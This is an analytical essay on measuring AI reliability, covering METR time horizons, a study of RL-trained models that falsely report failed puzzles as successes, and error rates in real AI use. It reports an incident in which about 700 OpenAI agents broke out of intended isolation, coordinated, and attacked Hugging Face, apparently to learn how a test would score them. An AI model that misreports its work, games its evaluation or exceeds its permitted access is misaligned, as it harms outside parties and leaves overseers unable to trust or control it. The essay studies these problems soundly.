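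| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

From o3 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon roughly tripled, while the 80% horizon grew by about a third. At face value, progress on work that a model can do fairly dependably was much slower than the 50% horizon implied. At 3.6 months per doubling, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is about a year behind its 50% horizon, twice the lag expected if the failure rate were constant throughout a task.

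One likely reason is that tasks of the same length aren't equally risky. Suppose an agent's tasks are split evenly between two kinds, with a constant hazard within each. Its 50% horizon is 30 minutes for one kind and eight hours for the other. For all the tasks together, its 50% horizon is about an hour and a half, but its 80% horizon is only 20 minutes, or 0.22 of the 50% horizon. METR's finding that GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others of similar length fits this explanation. If users can tell the two kinds apart, they can still give the agent long tasks of the safer kind.

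Another likely reason is METR's method. The largest changes METR found with other reasonable curves would cut Opus 4.5's 50% horizon to about 3 hours 8 minutes and double its 80% horizon to 54 minutes. The ratio between them would then be 0.29, close to the 0.32 that the constant-hazard model predicts. A large gap clearly exists, but these three models are weak evidence that it is widening, because the two horizons have grown at a similar pace over a longer period.

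The two ratios give very different 80% horizons for newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, so its 80% horizon would be 3 hours 52 minutes with a constant hazard, but only 1 hour 7 minutes at Opus 4.5's ratio. If GPT-6 Astra's "working week" is 40 hours, its 80% horizon would be 12 hours 53 minutes with a constant hazard and 3 hours 44 minutes at Opus 4.5's ratio. These projections are based on uncertain 50% horizons. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR writes that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

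Measuring a 99% horizon accurately would be harder still. Researchers would need many attempts at each task length to observe enough failures. They would also need to keep scoring errors to far fewer than 1% of tasks, or they would be measuring mistakes in the test. That standard is demanding, given that nearly half of τ-bench's original airline tasks had errors.

Reviewing a long task in stages may also do little to reduce undetected errors, unless the reviewer is better at judging the shorter parts. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour task, and a reviewer who misses 40% of failures checks it at the end. If the agent starts again whenever the reviewer finds a failure, about 29% of accepted results will be wrong. If the reviewer instead checks every five hours and the agent repeats only the failed parts, about 25% will be wrong. Checking in stages does save a lot of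 repeated work.

### Whether a model admits that it failed

An AI's work is much easier to review if the AI reports its failures. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models still do this after reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers.

The main task was Countdown, in which a model has to combine four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A program can check the result exactly. The researchers took a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that had already learned to report its failures, and trained it 20 separate times to solve the puzzles, using the same procedure but different random choices. They did not directly reward or punish admissions of failure.

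The 20 resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles. But when they failed, some admitted it only 26% of the time and others 90%. Admission rates varied 3.9 times as much as success rates, measured by standard deviation, and 7.5 times as much with another small model, OLMo-2-1B.

This difference could matter a great deal to a user. Suppose two models have the same benchmark score because each fails 60 of 100 tasks, and a checker catches every failure a model reports and half of the rest. If one model reports 26% of its failures and the other 90%, the checker misses about 22 failures from the first and 3 from the second.

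Staying silent is also less misleading than claiming success. Depending on the training run, the Qwen models falsely presented between 9% and 28% of their failures as successes. For 19 versions of a model with 7 billion parameters, the range was 2% to 59%. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.)

Very small differences during training changed this behaviour. When Feng and colleagues split the same calculations into batches of a different size, which should cause only tiny rounding differences, admission rates ranged from 19% to 85%. In another test, they continued training from the same half-trained model ten times with different random choices, and the final admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%. That was the widest spread in eight such tests, and the spread was usually much smaller.

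The training didn't consistently teach the models to hide failures. The average admission rate fell from 68% to 63%, but ten of the 20 models admitted failure more often than the original did. The results show that honesty about failure can change unpredictably while capability stays about the same, but they don't show that honesty declines as models become more capable.

Feng and colleagues think the behaviour varied because the training did little to control it. To test this, they taught models to say "Thanks for the question" without any rule about when to say it. After further training, some models never used the phrase and others used it 90% of the time. But when a marker in the prompt showed whether to use it, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly after the further training.

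This suggests that developers can make admissions more dependable by training for them directly. Feng and colleagues penalised a model for moving away from its original behaviour on puzzles it failed. The penalty made admission rates much more similar across training runs. It also lowered success rates for the 1.5-billion-parameter models, though the 7-billion-parameter ones did slightly better.

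A model may also have evidence that it failed and still not report the failure. Telling models that a checker had found their previous answer incorrect didn't make their admissions more consistent. Writing the start of the report for them had a larger effect. A company that gives an agent better tests may therefore also need to require it to report the results.

These were small models solving puzzles, and commercial developers train their models to do much more than find right answers. The researchers also trained a 32-billion-parameter model eight times, asking it in the prompt to report failures. The eight versions still admitted failure at widely different rates, from 6% to 63% by the researchers' cautious measure, but their success rates also varied, from 30% to 62%. Developers could check their own products for this problem by repeating part of the training and comparing how often each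 version admits failure, although this would be expensive for a large model.

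## Evidence from AI in actual use

According to OpenAI's records of everyday work, in October 2026 its coding agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The figures come from a report that Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026) dates to 18 November. On tasks of four to eight hours, OpenAI estimates that success rose from 13% to 35%.

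Success varied widely with the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and training environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

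Because of this variation, the overall rate can change even if the agents don't. Suppose half of the agents' tasks are monitoring and half are coding for the systems that run finished models. At the rates in the table, the agents complete 52% of the tasks. If monitoring grows to three quarters of the tasks, they complete about 66% without getting better at either job. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledged that part of its reported improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. But researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder work, in which case the figures would understate the improvement.

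### How OpenAI decided that an agent had succeeded

According to OpenAI's September report, an AI classifier examined records of agents' work, estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine. The November report used an updated method, so figures from the two reports may not be comparable.

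Leaving out uncertain cases could distort the reported success rate considerably. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. The uncertain cases probably include many of the errors that are hardest to detect.

The classifier can also miss errors. Like a rater's approvals during training, the successes it counts include both good work and failures it didn't notice. As an extreme example, suppose agents truly completed 15% of tasks in both March and October, and the classifier never rejected good work. If the share of failures it missed rose from 9% to 36%, that alone would raise the measured success rate from 23% to 46%. Nothing in OpenAI's reports suggests a change that large, and the agents surely did improve. But subtler errors would also raise the measured success rate, and the published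 figures can't separate the two effects.

OpenAI's researchers report finding errors in work that looked finished. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* says agents often need close supervision because apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction. Infobae reported that some researchers complained of "AI slop" that they had to review closely before using it in larger experiments. These accounts confirm that the problem exists, but they don't show how common it is or whether it was less common with earlier agents. The researchers are also experts checking work on their own projects, so they are probably much better at catching such mistakes than most users.

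In the six months covered by the September report, people stepped in to help at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Stepping in gives a person a chance to notice a mistake before the agent builds on it. As agents complete more work alone, people will have fewer of these chances and will have to do more of the checking at the end.

Checking AI output at the end can work well if the checker knows the problem thoroughly. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Schwartz, Rabanser and colleagues gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing resources to work on the main questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents produced complete papers, and the original authors rejected both. The original authors had spent months on the same questions, so their review was much tougher than most AI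 output gets.

The agents' own AI reviewers had already raised many of the problems that the experts later found. The agents added caveats to their papers and carried on in the same direction. Two papers are too few to show how common it is for AI reviewers to detect faults that the agents can't fix. The experts also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach.

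### The gap between benchmarks and real tasks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, while agents at Google do so on tasks that take about 9 minutes. He raised the OpenAI figure above what the company's data alone would give, to allow for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible and for tools that didn't work.

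Estimates based on benchmarks are far longer. Some forecasters convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a time horizon, using a rule of thumb that five extra points double the 80% horizon. Naam calculates that this method gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times his own figures.

Much of the gap may come from different ways of measuring the length of a task. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's tasks come from researchers who know their own systems well. Naam accepts that an expert may be up to ten times as fast as such newcomers. A tenfold difference would reduce the gaps to about 3.3 and 4.1 times, or six to seven months of progress at METR's reported doubling time of 3.6 months. But if experts were only three times as fast, the gaps would still be 11 and 14 times.

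Real work is also messier than benchmark tasks, and people may disagree about whether it was done well, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out. This helps explain why benchmark results are higher than results in actual use.

Another reply to Naam is that success on OpenAI's tasks has risen quickly. Applying METR's formula for time horizons to OpenAI's success rates for March and October allows a rough comparison with METR's trend. This table shows the results, treating the shorter tasks as 2 hours 50 minutes long and the longer ones as 5 hours 39 minutes (the geometric midpoints of the two ranges).

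| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months. That is slower than METR's latest trend but still very fast. The implied 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months, which fits Naam's claim that progress at the 80% level has been much slower than forecasters expected.

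The 80% figures, however, are sensitive to small changes in the data because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than the ones in the table. If agents had completed 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 36 minutes, more than twice as long, even though the agents would have done worse. Naam's estimates use more of the companies' data than this calculation does, but Google has published figures for only one period, so its trend is unknown.

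Zvi is much more impressed by recent progress than Naam. He points to METR's investigation at Anthropic and sees no clear bottleneck that would slow progress. But the speedup METR measured there was in benchmark scores, and Anthropic hasn't published task records as detailed as OpenAI's. Both could be right if AI capability on well-defined tests is accelerating while reliability on ordinary work improves slowly.

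OpenAI's researchers have little reason to become complacent about an agent that fails on more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. The theory that people stop checking for errors once they become rare applies better to work that agents do well, such as monitoring training runs. Even there, agents fail about one time in five, and a monitoring agent that overlooks a problem may leave no sign that anything went wrong.

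### Twice as much code

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 to double output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before merging. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

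The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of them. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. They estimate that the tools raised output by about 46%, which is their main and fairly cautious figure. The pull requests also got longer, so developers weren't simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

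Human review didn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. These figures imply that the number of pull requests that no person other than the author had reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

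AI reviewers filled much of the gap. They covered about 19% of pull requests at first and 84% by the end.

Reverts, which are pull requests that remove an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. One might expect more of them if AI had filled the program with bugs. The share of pull requests that developers merged drifted down from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat.

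### How hidden faults can leave reverts flat

Developers revert a change only if somebody notices a fault and decides that removing the change is better than repairing it. In this invented example, developers revert every fault they find, and reverts are always 2% of changes:

| | Changes | Faulty | Found and reverted | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| With AI, same quality and same checking | 3,000 | 120 | 60 | 60 |
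| With AI, more faults that are harder to find | 3,000 | 240 | 60 | 180 |
| With AI, fewer faults and better checking | 3,000 | 75 | 60 | 15 |

A flat revert rate fits all three outcomes, including one in which AI has made the program much safer.

The worst outcome is less plausible if faults are easy to notice. A change that stops customers from logging in will produce complaints within hours, even if nobody reviewed it. The flat rate is therefore good evidence that AI didn't cause a surge in obvious, serious failures at this company. It is much weaker evidence about faults that can go unnoticed, such as a security hole, a calculation that is wrong for a few customers, or code that nobody will understand in two years.

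Fast growth in the number of changes can also make reverts look rarer than they are. If faults take two months to appear and the number of changes grows by 10% a month, dividing a month's reverts by that month's changes understates the revert rate by about 17%, because the reverts come from the smaller batch of changes made two months earlier.

AI-labelled pull requests were also 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. This figure does not measure how often developers undid AI's changes.

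He and colleagues looked for other signs of trouble by checking how often developers submitted a bug fix to the same part of the code within a week of merging a change. Fixes were more common after changes written by AI, but so were new features. Developers who used AI were busier in general, and the small difference that remained after accounting for this could easily be due to chance.

Less reassuringly, at April 2026 levels of AI use, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests as a whole. Some of these fixes may have repaired faults that AI had introduced, while others may have cleared old bugs that nobody had time for before, which would be a benefit. He and colleagues didn't have the company's bug reports, which would have helped to separate the two. They also had to sort the changes mainly by title, and AI tools may label the same work differently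 from people.

This company's experience may not be typical, because it gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, which suit AI best. Developers were also using AI more and more as each new model arrived, so the study couldn't separate the effects of successive models or show whether newer ones left subtler bugs.

### Do people still read the code?

Reviewers at other organisations also seem to write less about each change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes made with AI and to 46% for other changes. People also reviewed AI changes less often, typically by 8.1 percentage points.

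Fewer comments don't necessarily mean worse checking. AI tends to write longer code, which lowers the number of comments per line even if reviewers find just as many faults, and cleaner code needs fewer comments. But comments on changes with no sign of AI fell almost as far. Some of those changes probably involved AI that the researchers couldn't detect, and reviewers with more to read may have had less time for each change.

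Evidence from open-source projects is conflicting. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI received no explicit review before developers closed them. About two thirds of these came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing, which is where one would expect a project to be most careful.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects became much less likely to merge AI agents' pull requests without review. The share merged without review fell from more than half early in its data to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the 14% for people's own pull requests. Projects that skipped reviews did so far more often for new tests than for bug fixes, so they seem to have focused on reviewing riskier changes.

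These results can be consistent, because a project can review more of its changes while reading each one less carefully. At He and colleagues' company, humans approved about half of the pull requests without a written comment. The records don't show whether a given reviewer read every line and found nothing wrong or just clicked "approve." To find out, the company could plant known faults, as Yin and colleagues proposed for other work, and count how many these reviewers catch.

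### Invented cases in court

Courts have a longer public record of AI errors than most workplaces. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in New York, two lawyers relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions and told the judge, who imposed a $5,000 fine in June 2023.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of rulings that deal with material fabricated by AI in court documents. In May 2025 it listed about 120 rulings, of which 10 dated from 2023, 37 from 2024 and 73 from the first five months of 2025. By November 2025 it listed more than 500.

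Several changes would have raised the count even if newer models invented cases less often. Far more lawyers were using AI, as were far more people representing themselves, who may not know how to look up a case. Judges and opposing lawyers had also learned to look for fake cases after *Mata*, and publicity about the database probably brought more rulings to Charlotin's attention.

The count also leaves out errors that never led to a ruling. The opposing lawyer may not have checked, the two sides may have settled, or the judge may have ignored the fake case without mentioning it.

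Courts should still be fairly good at catching invented cases, because opposing lawyers are paid to find weaknesses in the other side's argument. As with invented references in scientific papers, the main problem is probably that nobody looked the cases up before submitting them, so these errors are poor evidence that AI's mistakes are becoming subtler.

As with scientific citations, a real case that doesn't support the lawyer's point is harder to catch than an invented one. Misrepresenting a case was also common long before AI, so a judge who notices it may not suspect a chatbot. If better models invent fewer cases but misread more real ones, Charlotin's count could fall while each document takes longer to check.

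### What medical notes leave out

Doctors increasingly use AI to turn recorded consultations into medical notes. A doctor reviewing a note can see an invented symptom on the page, but has to remember what the patient said to notice that an allergy is missing.

In a 2025 study for *npj Digital Medicine*, Elham Asgari and colleagues compared 450 AI-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. Clinicians found 191 invented statements and 1,712 omissions. They considered 44% of the inventions and about 17% of the omissions serious. But omissions were so much more common that there were more than three times as many serious omissions (about 286) as serious inventions (about 84).

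A hospital that judged its AI only by the false statements doctors reported would overlook most of the serious errors. The researchers found the omissions by going through the transcripts sentence by sentence, which a busy doctor won't do for every patient. Several of the researchers worked for a company that makes this kind of software, so independent checks would be useful. The study doesn't show whether omissions became a larger share of errors as models improved, because it didn't compare successive generations of models.

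### The attack on Hugging Face

More capable systems can also fail in ways that earlier ones couldn't. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' cybersecurity skills. METR later found that about 700 agents took part in the attack and exchanged messages, even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents seem mainly to have been looking for information on how the test would score them.

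A chatbot from 2023 could give dangerous advice, but it couldn't have organised anything like this. It lacked the skill to carry out a long series of technical steps, and it normally had no way to work with hundreds of copies of itself. Testing new models for the known failings of old ones, as Queen and Zou did, would not have revealed the problem.

The attack was severe but didn't stay hidden. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It then shut down the service that its agents used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

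Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents had caused it. Hugging Face had a strong reason to look for intruders, and a large attack leaves many traces. An agent that broke a rule inside OpenAI's systems, without harming anyone outside, might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

A single incident is little evidence of how often agents do this, but it does show a problem with counting all errors equally. An agent that behaves well in 99,999 runs out of 100,000 has a very low error rate, but the remaining run could do more damage than thousands of clumsy summaries.

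### Estimating the errors nobody found

The number of AI failures that become public depends on several things besides how often AI fails:

R = N × e × (1 − m) × r

The number of recorded failures depends on the number of outputs, the error rate, the share of errors people miss, and the share of caught errors that somebody records. If use triples, the error rate halves, and people become twice as likely to record the errors they catch, recorded failures triple. If the share of errors people miss also rises from 20% to 60%, recorded failures grow by only half, while undetected errors rise to 4.5 times their original number.

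People tend to find more errors when they pay closer attention, and fewer when the errors are subtler. A rising count of court cases therefore isn't evidence that models are getting worse, nor does a flat count of reverts prove that they are safe.

Comparing two independent reviews can give a rough estimate of how many faults people miss. Suppose one reviewer finds 60 faults in a set of AI-written documents, a second finds 40, and 30 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults, which suggests that the second reviewer's 40 are about half of all the faults, so the total is about 80. Between them the reviewers found 70, leaving about 10 undetected. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

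The method works worst for the errors that matter most here, the ones neither reviewer knows enough to recognise. It assumes that the two reviewers find faults independently. If the documents also contained 50 faults that neither could recognise, the estimate would still be 80, although the true total would be 130. Two AI checkers with similar blind spots would cause the same problem.

An organisation can estimate how many errors get past its checks by taking a random sample of AI outputs it has already accepted and paying experts to examine them far more thoroughly than usual. If the experts found faults in 12 of 400 outputs, the organisation could estimate that about 3% of its accepted outputs were faulty, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 5%. Repeating the audit after each change of model, with equally thorough experts and similar tasks, could show whether more or fewer errors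 were getting through.
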